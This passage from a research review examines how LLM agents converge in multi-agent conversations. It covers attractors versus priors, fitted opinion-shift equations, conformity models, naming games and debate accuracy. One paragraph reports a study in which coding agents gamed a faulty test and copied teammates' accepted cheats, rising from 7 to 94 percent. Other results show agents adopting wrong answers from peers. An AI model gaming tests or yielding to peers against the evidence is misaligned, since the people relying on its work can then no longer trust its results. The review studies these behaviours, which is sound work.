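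Six of the models then answered the questionnaires with one of their finished conversations in context. Their scores rose on all four scales, toward the human range. On the longer questionnaire, they more often endorsed relative truth, moral relativism, determinism and a conscious nature, and less often chose mechanistic explanations. The instructions alone caused some of the change, but adding the conversation caused more. The evidence from the longer questionnaire is weaker because each model answered it after only one conversation.

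The models' scores moved in similar directions but largely kept their order, so a model that had rated the world as safer than others did usually still rated it safer afterward. Such shared movement doesn't by itself make models more alike. Scores also rose on most scales after conversations that didn't end in bliss, so the movement didn't depend on it. Bliss may have an effect of its own, but that effect is hard to separate from differences between models, because the two groups of conversations came mostly from different ones.

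A conversation can also change whether a model states a belief at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 questions when asked without a conversation, but declined every one when its own conversation was in its context. In one reply, it explained that the conversation had established its uncertainty about its own nature.

### Whether the endpoint is a prior

These experiments show distinct kinds of convergence. Copies of one model often drift toward a similar style, while different models keep much of their own style and influence each other unequally. The theory of mixed learners also predicts unequal influence when priors differ in strength. But Haiku's resistance in a debate could come from a strong habit of commenting on conversations rather than from firmly held opinions. Agents can also come to write alike while keeping opposite stances, or shift their stated beliefs in the same direction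 without moving closer to agreement.

A prior covers only answers given without a conversation, so the bliss state does not count as one. Opus 4 opened its conversations with greetings and questions about experience, and it produced strings of emoji only after many exchanges. Its first replies did lean toward the topic of consciousness, and that tendency could count as part of its prior.

The argument for calling the endpoint a "prior" is that it comes from training. Different models reach different endpoints under the same instructions, and the endpoint changed from one Claude generation to the next. But training also determines how a model responds to each kind of message, and the endpoint can depend on those responses as well as on the model's default answers. Even chains of idealized learners converge to their prior only under strict conditions, which conversing models may not meet.

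"Attractor" is a safer term than "prior" for an endpoint that appears only in long conversations. "Prior" fits better when a model's solo answer predicts where the conversation will go, as it did for the partisan debates on climate change and gun violence. Any claim about an attractor should also state the rules of the conversation, because letting copies of Opus 4 stop when they chose was enough to keep them from reaching the bliss state.

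## Separating a model's prior from the effect of conversation

When a model's solo answer predicts the outcome of a conversation, the model's prior probably influenced that outcome, but the other agent may have too. To separate the two influences, researchers have estimated both from the same conversations, changed a model's prior through further training, and compared groups with the same agents working alone.

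Earlier experiments by Chuang and colleagues and by Taubenfeld and colleagues showed agents drifting from their assigned opinions, but neither study separated the effect of the model's prior from the effect of the conversation. Taubenfeld and colleagues also had each of 40 Republican agents debate another Republican. People who talk mostly with their own side tend to become more extreme, but these agents became more moderate, moving closer to the model's default view. Neither partner had been told to argue for moderation, so the model itself was the likely source of the shift.

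### An equation for opinion shifts

Brockers and colleagues measured these influences by fitting an equation to conversations between two agents. Each agent rated its agreement with a statement from −2 to +2 before the discussion and after each of five rounds. The equation predicts how far an agent's rating will move in the next round:

expected shift = a(y − x) + c(b − x) + g(2 − x) + k(f − x)

Here x is the agent's current opinion. Each term is the distance from x to another point, multiplied by a strength that the researchers estimated from the data:

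- The interaction term, a(y − x), pulls the agent toward its partner's current opinion, y.
- The topic bias, c(b − x), pulls it toward b, a fixed point for each model and topic.
- The agreement bias, g(2 − x), pulls it toward "strongly agree", whatever the statement is.
- The anchoring term, k(f − x), pulls the agent that spoke second toward f, the opinion with which the first speaker began. It is zero for the first speaker.

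Suppose the statement is that climate change is an important issue, and the agent mildly disagrees, at −1. Its partner spoke first, began at +2 and has since moved to +1. The topic attractor, b, is 1.5. If the strengths are 0.2 for interaction, 0.3 for topic bias, 0.05 for agreement and −0.1 for anchoring, the expected shift is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.15 − 0.3 = 1.0

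The agent should therefore move from −1 to 0. Its partner's current opinion contributes 0.4 and the model's leaning contributes 0.75. The negative anchoring strength pushes the agent away from its partner's opening position.

Varying the starting opinions makes it possible to distinguish these pulls, which cannot be done from the move from −1 to 0 alone. When both agents begin at −2, the interaction term is zero, so any systematic movement must come from a bias. The researchers also asked about the negated form of each statement. Negation reverses the sign of the topic attractor, but the agreement bias still pulls toward +2, so a tendency to agree with both forms indicates agreement bias.

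The equation also lets the strength of each pull shrink from round to round. In most models, the pulls faded within a few rounds, so agents could stop moving before reaching the attractor.

### What moved the agents

Topic bias alone predicted opinion shifts better than any other single term in all six models. Interaction came second in most of them. With all four terms in the equation, interaction tended to match or exceed topic bias in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1, the two strongest models in the study. The fitted strengths, averaged over the twelve topics, help explain why:

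| Model | Interaction | Topic bias | Agreement bias | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| Mixtral | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| DolphinMixtral | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

GPT-4o mini's interaction strength is a little over half of Llama's, but its topic bias is only a fifth of Llama's. Interaction therefore matters more relative to bias in GPT-4o mini because the bias is so weak, not because the agents persuade each other more. Both of the stronger models also changed their opinions less overall than the others. The comparison is approximate because the effects of interaction and bias fade at different speeds in different models. The two stronger models also differ from the rest in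 their developers and training, so ability may not be the cause. None of the six is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

DolphinMixtral is a version of Mixtral retrained to remove the restraints and preferences that post-training had added. Its topic bias was almost as strong as Mixtral's, but some of its attractors were milder. On whether vaccinations are necessary, its attractor was 0.86, compared with 1.99 for Mixtral, and on whether the earth is flat it was −0.69, compared with −1.96. In this pair of models, post-training seems to have affected the attractor's position more than the strength of its pull.

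The researchers inferred the topic attractor from conversations, so it may differ from the model's prior. They found that it correlated positively with the answers each model gave alone, with no assigned opinion. Llama's solo answer and attractor were close on the importance of climate change (2.00 and 1.84) but far apart on whether AI is dangerous (0.03 and 1.60). Part of the topic bias estimated with the equation may therefore emerge only in discussion, perhaps because a model produces arguments for one side more easily.

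A neutral average from an agent answering alone can also hide a lot of uncertainty. When asked whether abortion should be legal, DolphinMixtral averaged −0.01 because it gave all five possible ratings almost the same probability. Mixtral also averaged zero on whether AI is dangerous, but it chose the neutral rating almost every time. Agents with more uncertain answers tended to move less predictably in the next round.

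*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* tested a similar equation on agents with no assigned opinions. Three copies of a model diagnosed an illness from a set of symptoms and revised their answers over five rounds, each reading one other copy's answers. In the equation, each agent moves toward its neighbor and toward a hidden anchor. Adding adjustable numbers to an equation usually improves its fit to old data, so the researchers estimated the numbers from two runs and used them to predict the changes in a third.

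For Llama 3.1 70B, the equation explained 44 percent of the variation in those changes, compared with about 5 percent for equations without a hidden anchor. For Qwen3 32B, it did no better than the simpler equations. For OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, it did worse than always predicting the average change. So not all models show a stable pull toward a hidden anchor.

Even in Llama, the anchor may not be the model's prior. The agents' first answers already reflected that prior, so an anchor far from those answers must be a position the model reaches only on reconsidering. Every run had three agents, so the experiment can't show whether one agent would reach it alone.

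### Changing the prior

A good fit doesn't prove that the prior causes the pull. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this directly by training Mistral on a Republican persona's answers. Brockers and colleagues later ran a version that separately estimates the partner's influence.

They collected about 30,000 messages about climate change from the messaging app Telegram and had GPT-4o mini rate the opinion in each one. For each of the five opinion levels, they trained a separate copy of Mixtral on the 725 messages closest to that level. Each agent then ran on the copy that matched its assigned opinion, so an agent assigned −2 ran on the copy trained on strong disagreement. The table shows the attractor for each assigned opinion about whether climate change is an important issue.

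| Assigned opinion | Attractor in ordinary Mixtral | Attractor after matching training |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.29 | −0.28 |
| −1 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1.72 | 1.24 |
| +1 | 1.95 | 1.44 |
| +2 | 1.98 | 1.81 |

Training on strong disagreement moved the attractor by almost 1.6 points, from clear agreement to slightly below neutral. The assigned opinion was −2 in both cases, so the role prompt doesn't explain the change. Additional training alone doesn't explain it either, because the attractor moved by less than 0.2 in the copy trained on as many messages of strong agreement. This is good evidence that the pull comes at least partly from the model's weights.

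However, the attractor stopped far short of −2, and after training on mild disagreement it was still on the side of agreement. The experiment covered only one model and one topic. The fitted interaction strength also rose from 0.045 to 0.119, so the training may have changed how the agents responded to each other as well as their default answer.

### Groups compared with agents working alone

A solo control measures the effect of conversation without any equation. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) used one with groups of 25 agents. The agents had everyday roles, such as nurse or shop owner, and their starting opinions were spread evenly from strongly against to strongly for, with twelve on each side and one neutral. All the agents in a run used the same small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). They discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration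 or whether politics should move to the left for ten rounds.

In the groups, each agent read its own last message and those of its neighbors, which were either all 24 other agents or about six of them. In the solo control, it read only its own last message. Both versions began with the same first-round messages, so any difference between them arose later. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, scored each message's position from −1 to +1. Its scores were within one step of a human annotator's on a seven-point scale for 92.5 percent of the messages checked.

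The researchers measured variety by the variance of these scores, which is 0 when all agents hold the same position and 1 when half are at each extreme. Variance fell by an average of 44 percent among agents working alone and by 70 to 86 percent in groups, depending on who could read whom. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with lower variance than its solo control.

Variance started at 0.573 and ended at 0.324 in the solo controls and 0.113 in the groups. The solo controls, which had no contact, therefore lost a little over half as much variance as the groups. Someone who ran only the groups would have attributed the whole loss to conversation.

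Among the solo agents, variance fell to 0.315 in the second round and then stayed almost level. A pull toward the prior could have acted that quickly, since most of the movement in the two-agent conversations also came in the first round. But only the first-round prompt instructed agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion, with the most extreme agents told to "argue forcefully". Later prompts still stated each agent's role and initial belief but left out this instruction, so some of the 44 percent loss may come from the change in the prompt. In the groups, variance kept falling after the second round, which the missing instruction alone can't explain.

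The structure of the network made less difference than whether agents had any contact. Groups in which every agent read every other agent lost the most variety, but they differed clearly from the sparser networks in only one comparison. That difference was no longer clear when the researchers used the positions that agents declared for themselves.

### Why groups became more extreme

In 53 of the 108 groups, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side. In 21 of those groups, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The average distance from neutral started at 0.70, then rose to 0.78 in the groups but fell to 0.60 among agents working alone.

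A pull toward the prior can't produce this pattern by itself, because the solo agents had the same prior and roles and so should have become more extreme too. Adding a tendency to compromise doesn't explain it either. Suppose one agent is at +0.8, another is at −0.8, and the model's default is +0.3. If the agents move only toward each other or toward the default, both stay between −0.8 and +0.8, so neither can reach +1. In a larger group, compromise can't increase the average distance from neutral, because opposing views partly cancel out.

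Something about contact between the agents must therefore have made them more extreme. A tendency to follow the majority could do this by amplifying a small lead for one side. Measurement error is a less likely cause. Gemma tended to rate messages as more extreme than the human annotator did, but it also scored the solo messages, which became milder.

The prior may still influence which side wins. Fadel and colleagues did not compare the drift with each model's own position, but the solo answers collected by Brockers and colleagues can be used to predict the outcome for two of the same models. On whether abortion should be legal, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.89 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.01, where +2 is strong agreement. Both scored 2.00 on the importance of climate change. If the prior determines the side, groups built on these models should usually end in favor of protecting abortion. They might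 also favor environmental goals over economic growth, though the climate score measures a different question.

If the winning side instead varied among groups with the same model and topic, chance and conformity would be better explanations. The prior and the conversation could also both contribute. Reading other agents' arguments might make agents follow their assigned roles less closely, so that the prior influences them more in a group than alone. The prior would then determine which side wins, but the conversation would still be necessary for the result.

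### Prompts that slow the loss

Fadel and colleagues also tested three ways of preserving variety by changing what agents read and what the prompts ask of them.

Private Anchor has each agent write a private reply as well as a public one, and tells it to rely on its own view when writing the public reply. Role-Grounding Reasoning has the agent begin with an observation specific to its role, such as a nurse's concern about air quality, and tells it never to treat the number of people who agree as a reason.

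Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate hides the other agents' names, merges nearly identical arguments, and repeats the arguments of a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, reading the arguments in opposite orders, and its position changes only if both answers move in the same direction. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds also reads a devil's advocate argument for the other side.

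The table's count of one-sided groups includes only those that ended less varied than their solo control. The last column covers only the groups that lost half their variance.

| Prompts | Final variance | One-sided groups, out of 108 | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.113 | 53 | 2.84 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 46 | 3.88 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 47 | 3.64 |
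| Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate | 0.226 | 5 | 3.95 |

All three methods left more variety at the end, but most groups still lost half of their variance, only about one round later than they did without the methods. Private Anchor and Role-Grounding Reasoning seem to have preserved differences in the strength of agents' opinions more than differences in which side they took, since almost as many groups ended on one side as without these methods.

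The order-balanced method did much better on that measure. It may have worked partly by making agents harder to persuade, because it discards any change that depends on the order of the arguments. It also uses Gemma's scores to decide which changes to keep, and the researchers measured the result with the same scores, so the results may overstate how well it works. The researchers tested only the complete method, so it is unclear whether the devil's advocate or some other part produced the improvement.

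Even the best method ended below the solo average of 0.324. Changing only how agents respond to one another can't be expected to restore variety that is already missing when they work alone. Restoring it would require stronger roles or different models.

### Answers that change without any contact

Agents can also change their answers when they have no assigned opinion to abandon. For *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, five copies of GPT-4o first answered multiple-choice questions independently. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again under three separate conditions. It reconsidered alone, saw the other copies' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning. The researchers sorted the 5,200 cases by how much contact it took to change the answer:

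- In 37 percent of cases, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.
- In 18 percent, it held firm alone but switched to another copy's answer after seeing only the answers. These cases make up 29.3 percent of those that were stable alone.
- In 9 percent, it switched to another copy's answer only when it also saw the reasoning.
- In 32 percent, it never changed its answer. The other cases fit none of these patterns.

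Of the copies that changed their answers after seeing other answers, 55 percent had also changed them without seeing any. Attributing every change in a conversation to social influence would therefore greatly exaggerate that influence.

The sorting is not exact. A copy that would have changed its answer anyway counts as a solo change, even if the others' answers determined which answer it changed to. Also, a copy that kept its answer in its one solo attempt might have changed it in a second, so some of the apparent conformity could be chance.

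The solo rate also depends on how the researchers word the request. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9 percent of its answers when told to answer again and 17 percent when told to reconsider. Identical requests for a first answer produced different answers 22 percent of the time. Among other models tested on the original questions, the solo rate was 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

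These changes could occur without any pull toward one default answer. A prior is a distribution, so a model split between two answers can give one and then the other. The 37 percent figure comes only from questions on which copies of the model already disagreed, where such a split is most likely.

Even if an agent changes its answer only when another agent gives reasoning, that reasoning may be bad. The researchers selected 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from another agent. GPT-4o adopted the answer 65 percent of the time when the agent merely asserted it, 78 percent when the agent added text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87 percent when the agent gave a plausible but wrong explanation. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the useless text lowered adoption from 24 to 12 percent, but the wrong explanation raised it to 37 percent.

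### Whether drift only shows that role prompts are weak

Most experiments on opinions assign each agent a view. One objection is that an agent told to oppose vaccination is playing a part described in a short prompt. If it drifts when alone, it may just be playing the part badly, and the drift would reveal little about how agents with views of their own would behave.

Several results support this objection. The solo agents lost their variety just as the instruction about strong wording disappeared. Training Mixtral on matching opinions made its agents hold their assigned positions better. Chuang and colleagues found that opinions stayed divided when they prompted agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits one's beliefs. But when Fadel and colleagues gave 13 of their 25 agents a similar instruction, the groups still converged.

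Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied newer models that debated from their own opinions. The models included three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. They discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues in groups of two or three. A model's final choice matched its first 92 to 97 percent of the time.

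The tone of the debate changed much more than the models' choices did. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of their replies when instructed to seek common ground, compared with 10 to 19 percent when instructed to challenge one another.

The stability that Qian found is consistent with a shared prior, because a model that starts from its own default answer already gives the answer the prior favors. The result is harder to reconcile with strong conformity, but similar models may have agreed on many of the questions from the start, in which case they would have had little reason to switch.

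A weak role can explain why an agent leaves its assigned position, but not where it goes. In the fine-tuning experiment, agents with the same assigned opinion drifted toward different positions after their weights changed. Weak roles also can't explain why groups lost more variety than their solo controls, since the agents had the same roles in both. The objection does limit how far the results apply, because agents that begin with their own views have less distance to drift. Experiments with assigned opinions probably overstate how much those agents would change their minds.

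## How conformity turns a small bias into a consensus

A tendency to follow the majority could explain why groups in the opinion studies with solo controls became more extreme than the same agents alone. If every agent leans slightly toward one option, that option starts with slightly more support. Agents that follow the majority add to its lead, which draws in more agents. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, by Maya Okawa, uses an equation to predict when a slight lean will grow into a consensus.

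### The model

Suppose agents choose between options A and B in rounds, and each agent sees what the others chose in the previous round. Let m be the share of agents choosing A minus the share choosing B, so that m is 1 if everyone chooses A, −1 if everyone chooses B and 0 if the group is evenly split. For a large group of identical agents, the value in the next round is:

m(t + 1) = tanh[(J m(t) + h) / T]

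- m(t) is the group's average choice in round t.
- J is conformity, or how strongly the group's average choice pulls each agent. At zero, agents ignore one another.
- h is each agent's own bias. It is positive if the agent leans toward A and negative if it leans toward B.
- T is noise, or the amount of randomness in each choice. Okawa equates it with temperature, a setting that makes the program pick less probable words more often.
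- tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and brings large ones close to 1 or −1.

Physicists use the same equation to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up. The table shows its results for J = 1.5 and h = 0.05, starting from an evenly split group.

| Round | m at T = 1 | m at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
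| 2 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.033 |
| Long run | 0.88 | 0.033 |

At T = 1, about 94 percent of the agents end up choosing A. If they ignored one another, the same bias would give A only 52.5 percent. At T = 3, A never gets more than 52 percent.

The difference comes from the ratio J/T. While m is small, each round multiplies the lead by J/T and adds h/T. At T = 1, the lead grows by half each round until almost everyone has joined the majority. At T = 3, half of the lead disappears each round, and the bias adds back just enough to keep the lead at 0.033. Above the threshold of J/T = 1, even a tiny bias can produce a large majority.

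J also depends on how many other agents each agent sees. In Okawa's model, J is roughly λρN, where N is the number of agents, ρ is the fraction of the others that each agent sees, and λ is the pull of a single visible agent. If λ is 0.15 and an agent sees ten others, J is 1.5. If the agent sees five, J is 0.75, which is below the threshold at T = 1.

The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In a group of 11, a single agent changing its choice moves m by 0.18, more than three times the initial lead of 0.05. By chance, then, a group below the threshold can form a temporary majority, or a group above it can start in the wrong direction. Averaged over many runs, agreement rises gradually as noise falls.

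### Testing the model

Okawa first used questions with no right answer, so that any consistent preference was a bias. Agents either chose between the symbols O and I or read a short scenario and assigned a task to Jane or John. They saw one another's choices but no reasons, so arguments could not have persuaded them. Okawa varied the bias by changing the score that the model gave one option before the program picked an answer. At low temperatures, even a weak bias produced near-unanimous groups, but higher temperatures reduced the effect.

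Two more realistic tasks gave similar results. In one, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano planned how to invest $10,000 and revised their plans after seeing the others' proposals. In the other, groups of six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, one written by each model. At a temperature of 0.1, the groups settled on a biased choice within one or two rounds, favoring US stocks in the first task and their own model's answers in the second. At 0.8 and 1.4, initial biases had less effect.

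Lowering the temperature also makes each agent's own answer more predictable, so changing the temperature does not isolate the effect of conformity. With h = 0.05 and T = 0.05, the equation gives m = 0.76 even if J is zero. Growth in the bias from one round to the next is therefore better evidence of conformity than a high final level, though only a control in which agents work alone could show how much of that growth depends on contact between them.

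The sampling temperature may also not be the same thing as T in the equation. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly the same equation to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They measured how likely an agent was to choose an opinion at each level of support for it in the group. For the two models they tested at several temperatures, this relationship did not change significantly between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5. If the sampling temperature acted like T in Okawa's equation, that increase should have reduced the majority's pull to a fifth of its strength.

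### How much different models conform

Okawa also estimated λ and h for each model from the way its groups' choices changed between rounds. On the Jane and John task, DeepSeek V3 conformed most. The Llama models and one version of Qwen3 had little gender bias but still conformed noticeably. The GPT-4.1 models had negative λ, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano became nearly unanimous at low temperatures, which suggests that their agreement came mostly from each copy's own bias.

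*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) found that bias mattered more than conformity in all three small models tested. De Nobili placed copies of a model on a square grid, told each one whether its four neighbors were in the state "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated bias of 2.8 and a pull of 0.35 from each neighbor, so even four neighbors in agreement would have had only half the influence of the bias. In Phi-4 mini, neighbors had almost no influence. Groups of Mistral 7B reached nearly full agreement even at a temperature of 3.2, because the model's own preference was so strong.

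Most of the agents in these grids would have given the same answer on their own, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than one agent's answer. The grids would still look like social consensus to someone who saw only the final states.

### Noise, sparse links and mixed models

The equation suggests that designers can prevent a biased consensus by adding noise, letting each agent see fewer others, or mixing models that respond differently. In Okawa's symbol task, agreement weakened when agents saw fewer of the others' choices. But in the groups of 25 agents that Fadel and colleagues studied, cutting the number of others each agent read from 24 to about six made little difference. A sparse network may still have enough links to keep a group above the threshold.

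Mixing models works in theory because their biases may point in different directions and they may need majorities of different sizes before they switch. Okawa compared groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3) with groups containing one copy of each. As Okawa varied the added bias, m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the same-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. The equation predicted the mixed groups' results well from measurements of the same-model groups alone.

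Other mixtures of models have helped less. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested two combinations of small open-weight models and found that agents gave in to one another about as often as in same-model teams. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) cites an earlier study in which mixing models did not reduce convergence on tasks with correct answers. Mixing models is unlikely to help much if they share a bias or all follow the majority.

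Okawa also mixed copies of one model running at different temperatures. The bias score fell from 0.918 to 0.898 in the investment task and from 0.895 to 0.876 in the judging task. The first drop is about twice the uncertainty given for each score, but the second is smaller than the uncertainty in the original score, so the evidence that mixing temperatures reduces bias is weak.

### When a group settles against its members' bias

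Conformity can also keep a group on the side its members would not choose alone. Above the threshold, the equation has a second stable endpoint if the bias is weak. With J = 1.5, h = 0.05 and T = 1, a large group that starts with more than about 55 percent on B ends with about 92 percent on B, even though every agent leans toward A. The bias decides the outcome only if the group starts close enough to an even split.

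De Marzo and colleagues found this pattern in groups of 50 agents. When copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently converged on self-identification. When 90 percent of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group kept that position. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups chose renewable energy from every starting point, presumably because the model's bias was too strong for an initial majority to overcome.

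According to the fitted equation, groups of Gemma agents could get stuck on the side opposite their bias for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs. The share was about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. These figures may overstate how often groups would get stuck in practice. The agents saw only a list of names and opinions, with no arguments and no record of their own earlier choice, so they had little besides the majority to base their choice on.

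A temporary minority can also have a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 copies of Gemma. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the extra agents left. In the energy test, even 225 agents with a fixed position had no lasting effect.

Some of the shift that follows the arrival of a stubborn minority can happen without that minority. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 copies of Llama 3.2 discuss four policies, starting from moderate opinions on a scale from −2 to +2. When ten of the agents always strongly agreed with the policy, the others moved 1.5 to 1.9 points toward agreement. Groups with no such agents still moved 0.7 to 0.8 points in the same direction on vaccine mandates, immigration and climate change, but stayed put on AI regulation.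 The stubborn agents always took the "agree" side, so a general tendency to agree may have contributed to these shifts.

Agents can also copy behavior that they rarely show alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. The share that cheated rose from 7 percent among agents working alone to 94 percent among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Conformity may not be the whole explanation, because a teammate's cheat also shows how to pass the test. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the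 faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Naming games

A group can consistently favor one option even when its members show no preference at first. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports this effect in a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

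Groups of 24 agents soon settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Larger groups of up to 200 also settled on one. With ten letters to choose from, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no clear preference in their first choice, but some letters still became the convention much more often than others.

In groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents choosing between Q and M, an agent's first choice was M 50.8 percent of the time, which was not clearly different from half. After one encounter, agents nearly always repeated their letter if it had matched and switched if it hadn't. They treated the two letters alike, and the choices stayed close to even.

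A difference between M and Q appeared on the third choice. If an agent had picked M when its partner picked Q, then switched to Q when its next partner picked M, it chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Overall, M's share rose to 56 percent. Agents then met M more often, and it became the usual convention.

The group's preference therefore came from how the model responded to past encounters rather than from its first answer. The prior was neutral, so testing one agent with an empty memory would have missed the bias.

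In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to 11 word pairs. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate 1,000 groups per pair. Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created others and reversed a few. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama did the opposite, although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

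Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may already know from their training data how naming games end, and argue that the observed conventions can't be distinguished from the effects of that knowledge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the group's bias vary from model to model, which is hard to explain by memorized data alone. Knowing the game could explain why agents coordinate, but it gives them no obvious reason to prefer M to Q.

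### When chance picks the winner

A group of agents may reach agreement by chance even if they have no bias, either at first or in how they respond to one another. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, attributes this to agents hearing one another's words but not the probabilities behind them. An agent that is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat" has to say one of them, and the resulting lead can grow as listeners learn from that word. If the agent could pass on both probabilities, neither word would gain a lead.

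Tanaka's model also predicts how a small bias competes with chance. If the group starts evenly split, the probability that the favored word wins is approximately:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−sNh/α))

Here N is the number of agents, s is the number of words in each message, and α is how far a listener moves toward what it hears. The bias, h, multiplies the odds of saying the favored word by e^h. Suppose each message contains one word, α is 0.2 and h is 0.01. An evenly split speaker then says the favored word 50.25 percent of the time. That word wins in about 60 percent of groups of eight, 73 percent of groups of 20, and more than 99 percent of groups of 100.

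The outcome is more predictable in larger groups because each random choice has less influence on the group, while the bias acts on every message. The bias begins to outweigh chance at about α/(sh) agents, or 20 in this example. Faster learning makes chance more important because each random message has a larger effect.

Tanaka tested this with copies of GPT-4o choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won every time in groups of 800. With invented labels, early movement toward agreement slowed roughly in proportion to the square of the group's size in both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, as the theoretical model predicts. Flint and colleagues also found that outcomes became certain in large enough groups, but the size required ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words.

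### Telling amplified bias from chance

Bias and chance can both produce a consensus, so a single run can't show which one did. Researchers can tell them apart by repeating the run many times from an even split and counting how often each option wins. If two options are equally likely to win, the same one will win five runs out of five about once in 16 attempts, and ten out of ten about once in 512. Ten identical results are therefore good evidence of a systematic bias.

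Weak biases take more runs to detect. If one option wins 60 percent of the time, an experimenter needs about 200 runs to have a good chance of distinguishing this from an even contest. Repeating the test with larger groups can help because, under Tanaka's model, a weak bias should make one option win more often as the group grows, whereas without a bias the wins should stay evenly divided at any size.

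Experimenters should also run the test with the starting majority reversed, because a group that always begins with the same majority may always end with it, even if the model has no bias.

If the same option wins in repeated runs, that rules out chance but does not show where the bias comes from. Comparing the winner with the agents' first answers, given before any contact, can help identify the source. If the first answers already favor the winner, conformity may have amplified the prior. If they are neutral or favor the other option, as with Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay", the bias must have arisen from how agents respond to one another.

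## Whether discussion moves groups toward correct answers

Naming games, such as choosing between two letters, have no correct answer, so they show only whether agents agree. On a mathematics problem or a medical question, researchers can also check whether discussion makes the agents more accurate. They usually compare discussion with a majority vote in which each agent answers once, without reading the others' answers. Voting already benefits from having several answers, so discussion has to improve accuracy further to justify the extra computation.

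### Multi-agent debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then sees the question again with all the answers from the previous round and revises its own. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the copies agree, and the most common final answer becomes the group's. The researchers reported that debate beat a single model on six reasoning and factual tasks.

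Later work suggested that part of debate's early advantage came from the software that graded the answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave 300 grade-school math problems to five copies of Qwen2.5 7B. The 2023 method of reading final answers often failed to recognize correct ones. With that method, debate scored 75 percent and a majority vote 67 percent. When the agents had to state their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89 percent and the vote 94 percent.

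### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also proved a result about idealized debaters that would explain why debate adds so little. Suppose an agent's belief consists of three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6. It then hears an answer from a peer with the same belief and adds one count for that answer. With probability 0.6, the right answer now has four of six counts. With probability 0.4, it has three of six. The expected share is:

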